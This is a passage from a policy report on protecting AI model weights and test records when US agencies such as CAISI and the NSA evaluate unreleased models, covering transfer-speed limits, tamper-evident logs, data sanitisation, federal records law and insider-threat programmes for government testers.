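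These people had security clearances and worked at an agency that specialises in secrecy. The CIA has had years to improve, and the NSA is a different organisation, but a developer can't check either agency's security from outside. It can ask for a test theft before it delivers anything. RAND's fourth security level includes regular attempts to smuggle weights out of a system. The agency could load a worthless file the same size as the model and let a hired team try to steal it while a representative of the developer watches.

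### How long it takes to copy a model

Weights files are so large that a speed limit alone can protect them for a while. A trillion weights at one byte each make one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 100 megabits a second, an ordinary office connection, the transfer takes:

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

A thief could start the transfer on Friday evening and finish before Sunday. At one megabit a second, the same transfer would take about 93 days, so it would not finish during a 30-day review. If the developer stores each weight in two bytes, both times double.

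A thief who can run software next to the weights may be able to shrink them before stealing them. Engineers often compress models by storing each weight less precisely, which makes the answers somewhat worse. At two bits per weight, the terabyte becomes 250 gigabytes.

| Speed limit | Full terabyte | Compressed to 250 gigabytes | One page of text (3,000 characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 6 hours | Under a thousandth of a second |
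| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 23 days | About 0.02 seconds |
| 0.1 megabits a second | 2.5 years | 231 days | About a quarter of a second |

A limit of one megabit a second would let out about a third of the full file, or all of the compressed one, over 30 days, so it is less safe than it first appears. A limit of a tenth of that speed leaves a much wider margin.

A page of text could describe a valuable training method, and no practical limit on transfer speed would protect it, since even at 0.1 megabits a second it would leave almost instantly. If testers have to see the method, the developer can restrict it to a screen in a supervised room. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also list "canary traps", a form of deliberate misinformation. The developer could give each reader a slightly different version, so that a leaked copy would identify its source. This probably wouldn't catch someone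 who explains the idea in her own words.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on data transfer speed. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Both groups could be right about different systems. A limit of one megabit per second allows about 125,000 characters per second, far more than any team of people can read. But an automated test running 1,000 copies of a model at once, each writing 200 characters per second, would exceed that limit.

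In an isolated facility, most of this traffic can stay inside. The copies can write to computers in the facility at any speed, and only the scores and a few sample answers go out, so the developer can set a very low limit on outgoing data. On the developer's own servers, the answers travel to the officials over a network, so the limit has to be higher, but the weights should be on separate machines that the testers' accounts can't reach.

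A network limit doesn't stop someone from copying the data to a portable drive. A drive that writes a gigabyte a second could copy the whole terabyte in about 17 minutes. The network limit also has to be built into hardware, because an administrator could change a software setting.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had controls on some of the ways data could leave its systems, but a contractor, Charles Littlejohn, still took the tax records of thousands of people. He copied Donald Trump's tax returns and later those of many of the wealthiest Americans, and gave them to The New York Times and ProPublica. According to the Justice Department's court filings, he searched an IRS database with broad terms that hid what he was looking for. He got around the IRS's measures to detect and prevent large downloads and uploads by sending the records to a private website he controlled. He later saved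 the data on personal devices, including an iPod. He pleaded guilty in 2023 and received five years in prison.

Littlejohn had permission to use the database, so least privilege would have stopped him only if his account had covered fewer taxpayers. A tester could hide improper use of a model in the same way, by asking about one foreign power station among 500 routine questions about power stations. The number of queries would look normal, so somebody would have to read them to find the improper one. The developer and the government disagree about who that should be.

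### Who may read the logs

A developer may need to read the logs to find a stolen password, stop someone from training an imitation of its model, or check that the NSA is using the model only for the agreed test. RUSI recommends measures against these dangers, including logging and reviewing each session and looking for suspicious patterns of queries.

The questions officials send to a model can be more sensitive than its answers. If officials ask 40 questions about one make of water pump, the developer's staff could guess that the government knows of a weakness in it. In the classified benchmarking that the June order calls for, sending a question to a server that uncleared staff can read would itself disclose classified information. Officials could use the developer's servers for such a test only if the government had approved the servers and cleared everyone who could see the traffic.

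If only the government holds the logs, the developer has to take its word that nobody misused the model, which is weak assurance for a company whose rivals may be testing models with the same officials. The August framework reportedly requires detailed logs of who accesses the models, but Axios does not report whether developers may read them. Four remedies could help, and they work better together.

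Under a **split log**, the developer receives facts about each session and the agency keeps the contents. The developer might see that "Tester 14" logged in at 14:02, sent 3,000 characters and received 9,000. It could then close an account that was active at 3 a.m. or had downloaded far more than the others. It would not see the questions, but their timing could still suggest what officials were investigating, for example if a burst of queries came an hour after a cyberattack.

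A split log is easy to arrange in an isolated facility, because the agency controls the computers and can send the developer a summary. It is harder on the developer's servers, because a model normally has to receive a question in readable form to answer it. The developer's computers therefore handle the agency's questions even if the developer has promised not to record them. Confidential computing could keep the developer's staff from reading them. Without it, the agency would be relying on the developer's promise, which may be good enough for unclassified questions.

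With **delayed disclosure**, the agency releases the contents later, perhaps 90 days after the model's launch. The developer could then learn from the tests and check past behaviour. The delay doesn't help stop a thief during the test. It also doesn't suit questions the agency wants to reuse, because a developer that had seen them could train its next model to pass. Delay is most useful for ordinary safety tests, where the agency wants the developer to fix the problems found.

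An **independent custodian** could read the full log for both sides and answer the developer's yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone used the model outside the test plan. A federally funded research centre would be a reasonable choice, since its staff can hold clearances. But a custodian adds readers, and a central store of several companies' test logs would be an attractive target for spies. It would be better for the custodian to read the log inside the agency's facility, and only when there is a dispute.

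**Cryptographic commitments** give the developer evidence that nobody has rewritten the log since the agency recorded it. They rely on a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. The agency calculates a fingerprint for each log entry from three things:

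fingerprint *n* = hash(fingerprint *n* − 1, a secret random number, entry *n*)

Each entry's fingerprint depends on the previous one, so if an official deletes entry 50, the recalculated fingerprint of every later entry will be wrong. Without the random number, a developer that suspected the NSA had asked about a certain water pump could calculate the fingerprint of that question and see if it matched.

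Each evening the agency sends the developer the latest fingerprint, which is usually 32 bytes long and reveals nothing about the questions. If a dispute arises months later, the custodian reads the log in the facility, recalculates the chain and compares the result with the fingerprint the developer received. If an administrator had altered the log after that fingerprint was sent, the two would not match. A thief with enough access might well try to alter the log. The indictment of Joshua Schulte, the former CIA employee convicted of stealing the hacking tools, accused him of deleting records of his activity.

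A commitment can't show that the original log was complete or honest. If the agency never recorded 300 queries, the chain would still look perfect. To catch this, the two sides could seal a simple device at the model's connection that counts queries without storing them. If the device counted 41,200 queries and the log had 40,900 entries, the agency would have to explain the difference. Even with a complete log, the custodian would need the test plan to judge whether the 40 questions about water pumps were part of the test or preparation for an attack.

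For a classified test, the best arrangement is a split log with daily fingerprints, a sealed counter and a custodian for disputes. The developer could close suspicious accounts and eventually prove that someone had tampered with the log. It couldn't monitor the questions itself, so it would have to accept some risk of misuse during the test. Most of this is unnecessary for unclassified tests at CAISI, where the developer can see the session records immediately and the contents after the launch, except for questions that CAISI plans to use again.

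### How long agencies must keep logs

Logs are useful only if they still exist when someone notices a leak. The CIA took about a year to discover its loss, and a stolen training method might take even longer to appear in a rival's model.

The White House budget office changed the logging rules for civilian agencies on 22 May 2026. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) cancelled a 2021 memorandum that had made agencies store vast quantities of logs, some with no clear use. Agencies must now keep logs immediately searchable for at least six months and retrievable for a year. The logs must make it possible to identify who performed an operation and which items that person opened, changed or destroyed.

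The new memorandum covers CAISI's ordinary computers and any system that a company operates on an agency's behalf. It probably doesn't cover the NSA's systems for classified tests, because it exempts national security systems and certain systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. A developer that only gives officials a login to its own model is probably not operating a system on an agency's behalf, so the agreement has to specify how long the developer will keep its records.

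Agencies have until 2027 to meet the stricter requirements. Edwards (2026) reports that CISA published the technical guidance in August, which started a series of deadlines:

| Deadline after publication | Required level | Keeping logs | Protecting logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 1 | Retrievable for 6 months | Agency stores them |
| 180 days | 2 | Retrievable for 12 months | Encrypted in storage |
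| 320 days | 3 | Searchable for 3 months, retrievable for 12 | Encrypted in storage and transit, with regular fingerprints to detect changes |
| None | 4 | Searchable for 6 months, retrievable for 12 | Access only when needed, and two approvals to dispose of old logs |

The memorandum's minimum requirements include six months of searchable logs, but its own scale requires them only at level 4, which has no deadline. Fingerprints become compulsory only at level 3, in the summer of 2027. A developer whose model CAISI tests before then should ask for them in the agreement.

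Agencies also cannot delete logs after the one-year minimum unless a schedule approved by the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) allows it, as NARA's *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 3.2, Information Systems Security Records* explains. The schedule, NARA's *General Records Schedule 3.2* (2023), directs agencies to destroy cybersecurity event logs when they are 30 months old, or later if they still need them. It defines these logs as the ones required by the 2021 memorandum, which is no longer in effect. Until NARA updates the schedule, agencies would be wise to keep such logs for the full 30 months.

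Under NARA's schedule, agencies keep login records and audit trails for highly sensitive systems that are vulnerable to attack for six years after the user's account closes or the password changes. For other systems, they can destroy these records once they no longer need them. The agency decides which of its systems are highly sensitive, so a developer should ask the agency to put the test system in that category before the first tester logs in. Agencies may also use NARA's schedule for national security systems, or submit their own.

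Long retention is less attractive for session contents, because more people may eventually read them. After a suspected break-in, agencies must give their logs to CISA and the FBI on request, as far as the law allows, including any model answers the logs contain. Vought also wants agencies to consider using AI to analyse logs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI tools with broad access can show people information they aren't authorised to see. This could happen with an assistant with access to every test log.

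The agency should therefore keep two separate records: one of who logged in, when, and how much data they moved, and another of the questions and answers. It can then give investigators the login record without exposing the questions and answers. It could also keep the login record for six years while limiting access to the questions and answers to people on the test's access list.

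## Returning and destroying model information

When a test ends, copies of model information may be on laptops, servers and backup tapes, and in dozens of inboxes. The developer will usually want the agency to return or destroy all of it. The agency can agree to that for some items, such as the weights, but federal law requires it to keep others. The two sides should therefore decide before the test starts which kinds of items the agency will return, destroy or keep.

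### Closing down a test

On the last day, an administrator should close the testers' accounts and any accounts that software uses, because an automated test with its own login can keep querying the model after the testers leave.

Next, the test's sponsor should look for copies by checking the access log and asking everyone on the access list what they saved, printed or forwarded. The sponsor needs to ask because the log won't record, for example, that a tester retyped one of the model's answers into a slide.

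The agency should check what it must keep before anyone wipes anything. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), NIST's guide to erasing data, strongly advises system owners to consult their privacy, freedom-of-information or records officers first.

Copies in backups last the longest. If an agency keeps each nightly backup for 90 days, a file that staff delete on day 30 can still be restored until about day 120. Removing one file from a backup is often impractical, so the agency usually has to wait for the backup to expire. It should certify the deletion twice, once after wiping the main copies and again when the last backup containing the file expires.

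### Clear, purge and destroy

NIST's guide, also known as SP 800-88, is now in its second revision. NIST released a draft in July 2025, and Chandramouli and Hibbard's final version followed in September. It keeps the draft's three methods of erasing data:

| Method | How it works | Who could still recover the data | Reasonable use after a model test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrite everything the user can reach, or reset the device to its factory state | Possibly someone with specialist tools | A laptop that held only routine notes and stays in the same office |
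| Purge | Use the drive's built-in erase commands, destroy its encryption key, or demagnetise an older magnetic drive | Nobody, even with the best laboratory techniques; the drive may still be usable | Drives that held weights or training methods |
| Destroy | Melt, burn or disintegrate the drive | Nobody, and the drive can't store data again | Broken drives; paper |

Clearing a modern drive by overwriting it can leave data behind. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of storage, only 900 of which the user can reach. The drive may have stored data anywhere in the full 1,024, so overwriting everything the user can see could miss up to 124 gigabytes, enough for about 40 million pages of text. Repeating the overwrite doesn't solve this, and the guide advises against the old practice of overwriting a drive many times (up to 39 in some schemes).

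Physical destruction can also fail. Because modern drives store data so densely, the draft recommends against shredding or pulverising them unless they hold only the least sensitive data. Shooting a hole through a drive may leave parts that a laboratory can read.

NIST's guide doesn't bind national security systems, and the NSA has its own manual for destroying storage devices. A developer that gives weights to the NSA should ask for the method by name, since "securely deleted" could mean any of the three methods in NIST's guide (clear, purge or destroy).

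### Destroying the key instead of the data

If a drive holds only encrypted data, destroying every copy of the key makes the data unreadable. NIST calls this cryptographic erase and counts it as a way of purging. It typically takes a fraction of a second, while overwriting two terabytes of weights at 200 megabytes a second would take almost three hours.

Destroying the encryption key may be the only way to erase model information in cloud storage, where the agency can't reach the physical drives. It also makes every copy encrypted with that key unreadable at once, including backups that would otherwise last another 90 days.

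Destroying an encryption key makes data unreadable only if the data was encrypted before anyone stored it. If a tester saved the weights before turning on encryption, readable fragments may remain. Many organisations also back up their keys or leave a copy with a third party in case they lose the original, and anyone who finds that copy can read the data again.

In an isolated facility where the developer and the agency each hold one share of the key to the model weights, the developer can destroy its share when the test ends. The weights left on the drives can then no longer be decrypted, so the developer doesn't have to trust the agency to wipe them. This protection fails if an administrator copied the whole key or the weights while they were unlocked.

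The agency's own files need a separate encryption key. If the developer's share of the key also protected the testers' scores, destroying it would make those federal records unreadable. Separate keys also let the agency erase one company's files without affecting other companies' files on the same server.

### What a certificate proves

A certificate of sanitisation lists the drive's manufacturer, model and serial number, the method and tool used, how the result was checked, and who signed for it, where and when. After a test of an AI model, the certificate is good evidence that a named official used a particular sanitisation method on a particular drive. If someone later finds readable weights on that drive, investigators know whom to question.

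The signature doesn't guarantee that the method worked. Blancco, which sells erasure software, notes that the final guide distinguishes verification, which means checking that the operation finished, from validation, which means deciding whether it removed the data. For example, a demagnetising machine can run perfectly on a flash drive without erasing anything, because flash memory isn't magnetic.

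A certificate also can't prove that no other copy exists. Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that if an organisation hasn't tracked its drives from the start, its certificates show only that it wiped the drives they cover. The agency should therefore list every drive that receives model information and compare the list with the certificates at the end. If the list has 12 drives and only 11 have certificates, someone has to find the twelfth. The comparison still wouldn't reveal an unlisted drive, such as one a tester brought from home.

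The guide makes information about backups optional on the certificate, but a developer should insist on it and also ask for a separate list of everything the agency has kept, with the legal reason for keeping each item and the date the agency expects to destroy it. Without that list, a developer that receives a certificate for 12 clean drives could wrongly assume that the agency has nothing left.

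### Why an agency may have to keep the material

Under the Federal Records Act, an agency can't destroy a federal record merely because it promised to in a contract. The U.S. Code's *Public Printing and Documents* defines records in section 3301 of title 44. The definition has two parts, and recorded information must meet both:

- A federal agency made or received it under federal law or in connection with public business.
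- The agency has preserved it, or ought to, as evidence of what the government did or because the data in it is informative.

A record can be in any format, including a chat message, but duplicates that an agency keeps only for convenience are not records. If an agency and the Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives, disagree about whether something is a record, the Archivist's decision is binding. An agreement that calls every test result a "non-record" therefore doesn't determine whether the results are records.

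The eCFR's *Creation and Maintenance of Federal Records*, the online text of the records regulations, states that material marked "confidential" is still a federal record if officials use it in public business. When an agency can't tell whether something is a record, it should treat it as one.

Agencies may destroy records only under a disposal schedule, a list approved by the Archivist that sets how long to keep each type of record. If no schedule covers a record, the agency has to keep it. General schedules cover the types of records that most agencies have, and an agency can propose its own schedule for the rest.

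The National Archives' *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023) is the most useful general schedule for developers. It covers transitory records, which are needed for only a short time (generally under 180 days), and intermediary records, which are steps towards a later record. The agency may destroy intermediary records once the later record exists. Raw answers that testers convert into a score sheet could be intermediary records, which would let the agency delete them almost at once.

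But the schedule is for records that don't document significant decisions or actions. If the Commerce Department restricted a model because of 12 alarming answers, those answers would be evidence for a significant decision. The agency should use this schedule only for routine output.

A schedule also stops applying while a hold is in force. Under the records regulations in the eCFR, it is unlawful to destroy a record that is subject to a freedom-of-information request, a litigation hold (an instruction to preserve possible evidence for a lawsuit) or any other requirement to retain it. The eCFR's *Disclosure of Government Information* also bars offices of the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, from disposing of records while an information request, appeal or lawsuit about them is pending.

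Whether a record survives can therefore depend on when someone requests it. Suppose a schedule allows CAISI to delete a set of answers on day 60. A journalist who requests them after CAISI has deleted them will get nothing, but if she asks on day 59, CAISI must keep them until the request and any lawsuit are over, which could take years. CAISI may still have grounds to refuse to release them.

An agreement should require the agency to tell the developer about a hold, move the material off the test system and reduce the number of people who can open it. The eCFR's *How do agencies report incidents?* requires an agency to report promptly to the National Archives if it destroys a record too early, even by accident.

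### Four ways round the problem

#### Leaving material on the developer's servers

The National Archives' August 2026 memorandum, *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, supports this approach. An agency has not necessarily "received" a model's output if the output stays only on a company's platform. The output usually becomes a record if officials save it to an agency system and use it for official business.

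However, the memorandum mainly concerns officials who use AI to write or do research, whereas testers study the model's answers themselves. If an agency left all the answers with the developer, it might be unable to explain its own conclusions, and the company would hold the only evidence against it. Data created for the government's use can also be a federal record if the government legally controls it, so an agreement that let CAISI order the developer to preserve or produce test data at any time might turn that data into federal records. Leaving material with the developer is therefore best for answers that nobody relied on.

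#### Treating working copies as non-records

An agency can destroy non-records without the National Archives' approval. A tester's rough notes are non-records if she never circulates them and nobody relies on them for a decision. Under the regulations, the agency must keep her working files if she shares them for official purposes and they contain unique information that helps explain what the agency did. If she shows a colleague a page of comments on a model's strange answer, the agency could have to keep that page.

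This approach works well for spare copies and abandoned drafts. Using it for anything more important would give testers a reason not to discuss their findings, which would make the tests worse.

#### Obtaining a specific schedule

CAISI could ask the Archivist to approve a records schedule for model tests. The schedule might allow CAISI to delete routine answers after six months but require it to keep scores for ten years. The Archivist considers the government's needs, private rights and historical value, according to PolicyRisk's *Government's Spring Cleaning*, a summary of a federal notice. A developer could use the public comment period to explain why its secrets need a short retention period.

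Approval to destroy records takes too long for an agency to wait until after a test to request it. PolicyRisk's *Comment Period Opens on Government Record Disposal* (2026) describes proposals published on 26 February with comments open until 13 April. Those 46 days are longer than a 30-day test, and the Archivist still has to decide afterwards. A single disposal schedule could cover every future test, so getting one approved in advance is the best solution for material that the agency creates.

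#### Returning material instead of destroying it

An agency can return model information only if it isn't a record or the rules permit the transfer. Section 3314 of the U.S. Code forbids agencies to "alienate" records, as well as destroy them, outside the official procedures, and the regulations treat an unauthorised transfer as unlawful removal.

A loan is more promising. The regulations say that whether loaned material counts as "received" depends on the terms of the loan and how the material is used, and they advise agencies to ask a lawyer. The National Archives' memorandum says, for example, that data an agency must return to a vendor after training an AI system is probably not a record. A developer could lend weights on similar terms, with a return date and a signed statement that it still owns them.

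Retraining could undo this, because the memorandum treats AI software as a federal record if an agency significantly modifies a commercial product so that its code is unique. If the NSA retrained a copy of a model to remove its safeguards, the altered weights might become a federal record that contained almost everything in the original. This may not apply to an unreleased model, which isn't yet a commercial product. To be safe, testers should do any retraining on the developer's servers, or the loan agreement should cover altered copies.

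### Five items left after a 30-day test

Suppose CAISI has tested an unreleased model for 30 days on the developer's servers. It never held the weights, but its own systems contain five items: the testers' prompts, the model's outputs, a score sheet, a classified assessment and an email in which a tester quotes the developer's training method. No hold is in force. The table shows the most sensible way to handle each item, though the agreement or an existing schedule could change the details.

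| Item | Who owns it? | Must CAISI keep it? | Who may read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The government, if its employees wrote them | Yes, if they support a finding; no, if nobody used them | People on the test's access list; the developer after launch, except for prompts CAISI will reuse |
| Outputs | Depends on the agreement; CAISI controls its saved copies | Yes, if they support a finding; routine ones may go under a schedule | People on the test's access list, and the developer |
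| Score sheet | The government | Yes, for as long as a schedule requires | Officials who need the results, and the developer |
| Classified assessment | The government | Yes, under a schedule and the classification rules | Cleared people with a signed agreement and a need to know |
| Email quoting the method | The government owns the email; the developer still owns the secret | Yes, if it concerns official business; spare copies may go | The few people who need the method; others get a redacted copy |

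CAISI should keep each prompt with its output, because an output is hard to interpret without the prompt. If CAISI ran 40,000 prompts and 300 of the outputs affected its conclusions, it should keep those 300 pairs and a description of how it chose them. It should also keep a random sample of the rest, perhaps 500 pairs, so a reviewer can check whether the testers ignored contrary evidence. It can then delete the remaining 39,200 pairs if they are non-records or a records schedule permits it.

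The results on the score sheet are derived from the developer's secrets, but owning the model doesn't give the developer ownership of CAISI's measurements, just as a restaurant doesn't own an inspector's report on its kitchen. A duty to return the developer's information therefore doesn't automatically include the scores. The sheet may still contain secrets, for instance if a note explains exactly how a safeguard works, and the Trade Secrets Act continues to protect that note while CAISI keeps it.

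The classified assessment has to stay with the government. The developer can read it only if someone on its staff meets the same three conditions as an official. If nobody does, CAISI could write an unclassified summary of what the developer needs to fix.

The email is the hardest item because the developer would like CAISI to cut out the quotation, but the regulations define an unauthorised deletion from a record as alteration. CAISI should keep the original in a restricted folder and give other readers a copy without the quotation. It should also delete duplicates from the inboxes of people who don't need them. A copy on which a recipient acted may be a separate record, so the records officer has to check it before deleting it. The tester could have avoided these steps by writing "the method the company described on Tuesday" instead of quoting the description.

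### What nobody can delete

No certificate can cover a tester's memory of a training method, so her signed promise still matters after CAISI has wiped every drive.

Deleting the agency's copies also doesn't remove information it has already passed on. If CAISI sent scores to the Treasury and the Treasury briefed a foreign regulator, each recipient has its own copies, and the regulator is subject to its own country's archive laws. CAISI can ask them to delete the scores and confirm the deletion, but it may have no power to make them.

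Training an AI program on the tested model's outputs creates another kind of copy. If an agency trains a program this way to recognise dangerous answers, deleting the outputs afterwards won't remove what the program learned from them. The agreement should forbid such training or require the agency to list every program it trained this way.

A developer can make some of the information people remember useless by changing what it describes. It can replace passwords, move a launch date and stop using predictable names for its servers, but a training method is much harder to change. Predictable habits helped outsiders find Mythos, so these changes are worth making after every government test.

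### Keeping evidence in case the model causes harm

Suppose a model passes its test in June and helps criminals shut down a hospital in December. Investigators will want to know whether the testers saw any warning signs, what they told the developer, and whether the developer released the same model it had submitted for testing. If the agency had deleted all its information about the model in July, nobody could answer these questions with confidence.

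The developer has good reason to worry that stored secrets will leak. It may also want to avoid leaving evidence for a future lawsuit, but the government shouldn't help it do that. The records regulations require agencies to document their work well enough to let Congress scrutinise it and to protect the rights of people the government's actions directly affect. Patients harmed by a model would have a strong interest in what its testers knew. Good records can also protect a developer, for example by showing that it fixed every problem CAISI reported.

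Article 78 of the EU AI Act shows that lawmakers can require deletion once information has served its purpose, but checking a past decision can itself be a reason to keep evidence. The compromise is to keep a small evidence file and delete or return the rest. The file should contain the test plan, the score sheet, the selected prompts and outputs, any warnings to the developer, and the digital fingerprint of the tested weights. It should leave out the weights, any explanation of the training method that the findings don't depend on, and unused answers. The agency could reasonably keep this file while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, provided a retention schedule allows deletion then.

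The file would still be dangerous in the wrong hands, because the answers that alarmed testers may include working instructions for an attack. The agency should encrypt it and require two people's approval each time someone opens it.

The developer should keep the tested weights for the same period. A score sheet records that a model failed to break into a test network, but investigators can't repeat the test without the weights. Storing two terabytes costs a frontier developer very little, and the fingerprint would show whether the developer had handed over the right file.

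## Insider-risk standards for government staff

An agency can't erase what a tester remembers, so it has to choose testers it can trust and notice quickly if one starts to misuse her access. The US government has elaborate rules for both, but most concern classified information. Much of what developers show CAISI is unclassified, so those rules may not apply to the people who see it.

### Screening and clearance

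Before an agency investigates an applicant, it rates how much damage someone in that position could do. Ordinary civilian posts are rated low, moderate or high risk. Posts whose holders could harm national security also have a sensitivity level of noncritical-sensitive, critical-sensitive or special-sensitive. Higher ratings require deeper investigations.

A manager could rate a CAISI model-testing post as low risk because the work is unclassified, and someone who will use a model with its safeguards off would then get only a shallow investigation. A high-risk rating would bring a much more thorough investigation without requiring a clearance.

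To decide whether to grant a clearance, officials compare the results of a background investigation with 13 adjudicative guidelines on subjects such as foreign influence, debts, drug use, criminal conduct and past handling of protected information. They weigh the whole record, so a debt the applicant is repaying may not count against her. The guidelines help officials find people who might endanger the country, but none specifically covers someone who would favour one AI company over another. A tester with a top-secret clearance could therefore still be a poor choice to handle the secrets of her former employer's rival.

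Investigators used to recheck clearance holders every five or ten years. Under continuous vetting, computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records and alert the agency when something changes. A reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0 has been extending continuous vetting from clearance holders to other federal staff. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs the checks for much of the government.

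An alert is useful only if somebody deals with it. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that, after contractors complained, DCSA was gathering information on how it manages and resolves alerts. Agencies may also be unsure what they can do about an employee's misconduct. *Agencies have a new question to answer about employee misconduct* (Pedersen, 2026) says new rules could give them another way to act on what continuous vetting uncovers, if they are ready to use it.

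### Foreign contacts and finances

People with access to classified information or in sensitive posts must also themselves report, among other things, private foreign travel, close and continuing relationships with foreign nationals, and any contact with someone they suspect of working for foreign intelligence. Those in the most sensitive posts must report foreign bank accounts and property, debts more than 120 days overdue, and windfalls of $10,000 or more.

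A CAISI tester in a non-sensitive post doesn't have these duties, although ethics rules may require her to disclose some of her finances. Even a tester who has them might not think to report the most likely approach. *The next counterintelligence threat may be hiding in federal hiring* (Kyzer, 2026) warns that foreign adversaries exploit résumés, recruiting and professional relationships. A supposed recruiter might offer a tester $2,000 for a short paper on trends in model evaluation. The fee is too small to count as a windfall, and the recruiter may seem ordinary. An agency should therefore ask testers to report every paid request about their field, whoever it comes from.

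### Executive Order 13587 and the 2012 Minimum Standards

President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 in October 2011, after the army analyst Chelsea Manning had given WikiLeaks a huge collection of classified documents. It requires every agency that operates or uses a classified computer network to have a programme for deterring and detecting insider threats. An interagency task force then wrote the Minimum Standards, which the president issued in November 2012. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) reproduces both. There are six standards:

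| Standard | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Senior official | Put someone in charge who writes the agency's policy, reports to its head every year, and consults lawyers and privacy officials |
| Analysis and response | Combine information from security, counterintelligence, personnel and other offices; document each case and resolve it promptly |
| Programme staff | Train them in counterintelligence, privacy law and when to refer a case to investigators |
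| Access to information | Let programme staff see relevant personnel, travel, security and financial disclosure files |
| Monitoring | Be able to monitor users on all classified networks; have cleared employees sign that they know about it |
| Awareness | Train all cleared employees within 30 days of starting and every year after that; give them a secure way to report concerns |

The second standard is the most valuable, because several offices may each have one harmless-looking piece of a serious problem. Suppose a tester's supervisor knows she is angry about a missed promotion, the security office knows she has large debts, and a server has recorded her opening files outside her task. Any one of these facts would justify at most a conversation, but together they justify a closer look, which can happen only if one office has all three.

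The deadline for awareness training is too late for a short review. An analyst who joins the agency on the first day of a 30-day review could finish it before the agency has to train her. An agreement with a developer should require the training before her account opens.

### From an alert to an inquiry

User-activity monitoring records much more than an access log does. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2017) says the software should capture keystrokes, screens and the contents of emails and chats, and track copies of files. The software must also let staff set triggers, which are rules that produce an alert when a user does something unusual.

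Suppose an NSA analyst prints 60 pages of test results at 11 p.m. Under the guide and the Minimum Standards, the agency might respond like this:

1. Programme staff have already set a trigger for large print jobs at night, and the agency's lawyers have approved it.
2. Software on the analyst's computer records the print job and sends an alert.
3. A member of the programme staff looks at what she printed and what she was doing beforehand. If she had a briefing at 8 a.m., the matter may end there.
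4. If there is no obvious explanation, staff compare the alert with other information, such as her foreign travel and any earlier security violations.
5. The programme opens an inquiry and documents it. An interviewer may warn her that her answers could be used against her and that she needn't incriminate herself.
6. The programme closes the case or refers it to security staff, an inspector general or law enforcement. If there are signs that classified information has reached a foreign power, the agency must tell the FBI immediately.

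The guide recommends keeping the triggers secret even from the IT staff who install the software. Administrators usually have the widest access, and one who knew that printing 50 pages set off an alert could avoid it by printing 49. The guide also describes agencies that have supervisors, colleagues or outside staff review the work of the people who do the monitoring. This is sensible because anyone who can read everybody's screen is also a considerable insider risk.

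### The gap for unclassified information

The national policy defines an insider as anyone with authorised access to any US government resource, which would include every CAISI tester. But its requirements apply only to people with access to classified information, and the standards make agencies monitor only classified networks and train only cleared employees.

A CAISI scientist without a clearance might hear a training method on a call and type notes on an unclassified laptop. The Trade Secrets Act forbids her to disclose the method, but the Minimum Standards don't require her agency to monitor the laptop, teach her how spies recruit people, or compare her supervisor's concerns with her computer records. If she had a clearance for other work, she would get the training, but her agency could still leave the laptop unmonitored.

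The policy also defines an insider threat as a threat to the security of the United States. A leaked release date could cost a developer millions of dollars without affecting national security. An agency could reasonably argue that the definition still covers such a leak, because it includes damage to the agency's own capabilities and developers would stop submitting models to an agency that leaked. But a developer shouldn't have to depend on that argument.

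Agencies often have the legal basis to close this gap. The standards require cleared employees to acknowledge that their activity on unclassified networks may be monitored, and they require a warning banner on those networks. The task force's guide recommends extending monitoring to unclassified networks, while noting that the standards do not require it.

Most agencies seem to have done only the minimum. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Insider Threat Program* (2022) found that the agency's programme worked properly for classified systems but excluded unclassified ones, which made up the vast majority of NASA's systems and included many that held high-value assets. The auditors called this exclusion common among federal agencies. NASA's programme had one full-time employee and two contract staff, and officials said a lack of people, technology and money made it hard to expand.

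As with CAISI, much of what a spy would want from NASA is unclassified. NASA agreed to study the insider risk to its unclassified systems and planned to assemble a team for this by December 2023, according to FedScoop's *NASA agrees to insider threat risk assessment of unclassified systems*. The audit is more than four years old, so NASA and other agencies may have widened their programmes since.

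### What could fill the gap

The August 2026 framework might fill it, but its requirements on insider risk are unpublished, so for now a developer has to look elsewhere.

The closest thing to a general rule is control PM-12 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). The one-sentence control calls for an insider-threat programme with an incident team drawn from several disciplines. NIST adds that the standards for classified settings "can also be employed effectively" to protect CUI and other information, but this is only a suggestion. An agency with a programme for its classified network could argue that it already satisfies PM-12, so a developer that cites the control in an agreement should specify that it applies to the unclassified systems used in the test.

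Storing the information on a national security system could also help. *Insider Threat Overlays* (2018), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), sets out extra controls for these systems. The controls apply to CUI as well as classified information, so a developer's unclassified documents get more protection if the NSA keeps them on such a system than on an ordinary office network. This is less practical for CAISI, because moving all its files to such a system could shut out the scientists who need them.

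An agency can also write a stricter policy of its own. CISA updated its insider-threat guide in September 2026, adding advice on remote work, AI and detecting risks (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide With New Mitigation Advice*). Although the guide is only advisory, CAISI could use it to avoid designing a programme from nothing.

Contractors have separate rules. Those with clearances for classified work must run insider-threat programmes, a requirement that DCSA's *Information on Pending Insider-Threat Program Requirements for Industry* traces to the same 2011 order. For CUI on contractors' systems, agencies can write the requirements of another NIST publication, SP 800-171, into the contract. These include training staff to recognise insider threats, but not a full insider-threat programme. A contractor without a clearance may therefore have to protect its computers well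 but do little to identify staff who are in trouble.

A condition set by the developer is the most dependable solution, since it can cover exactly the people and systems in the test. For an unclassified test at CAISI, the agreement could require that:

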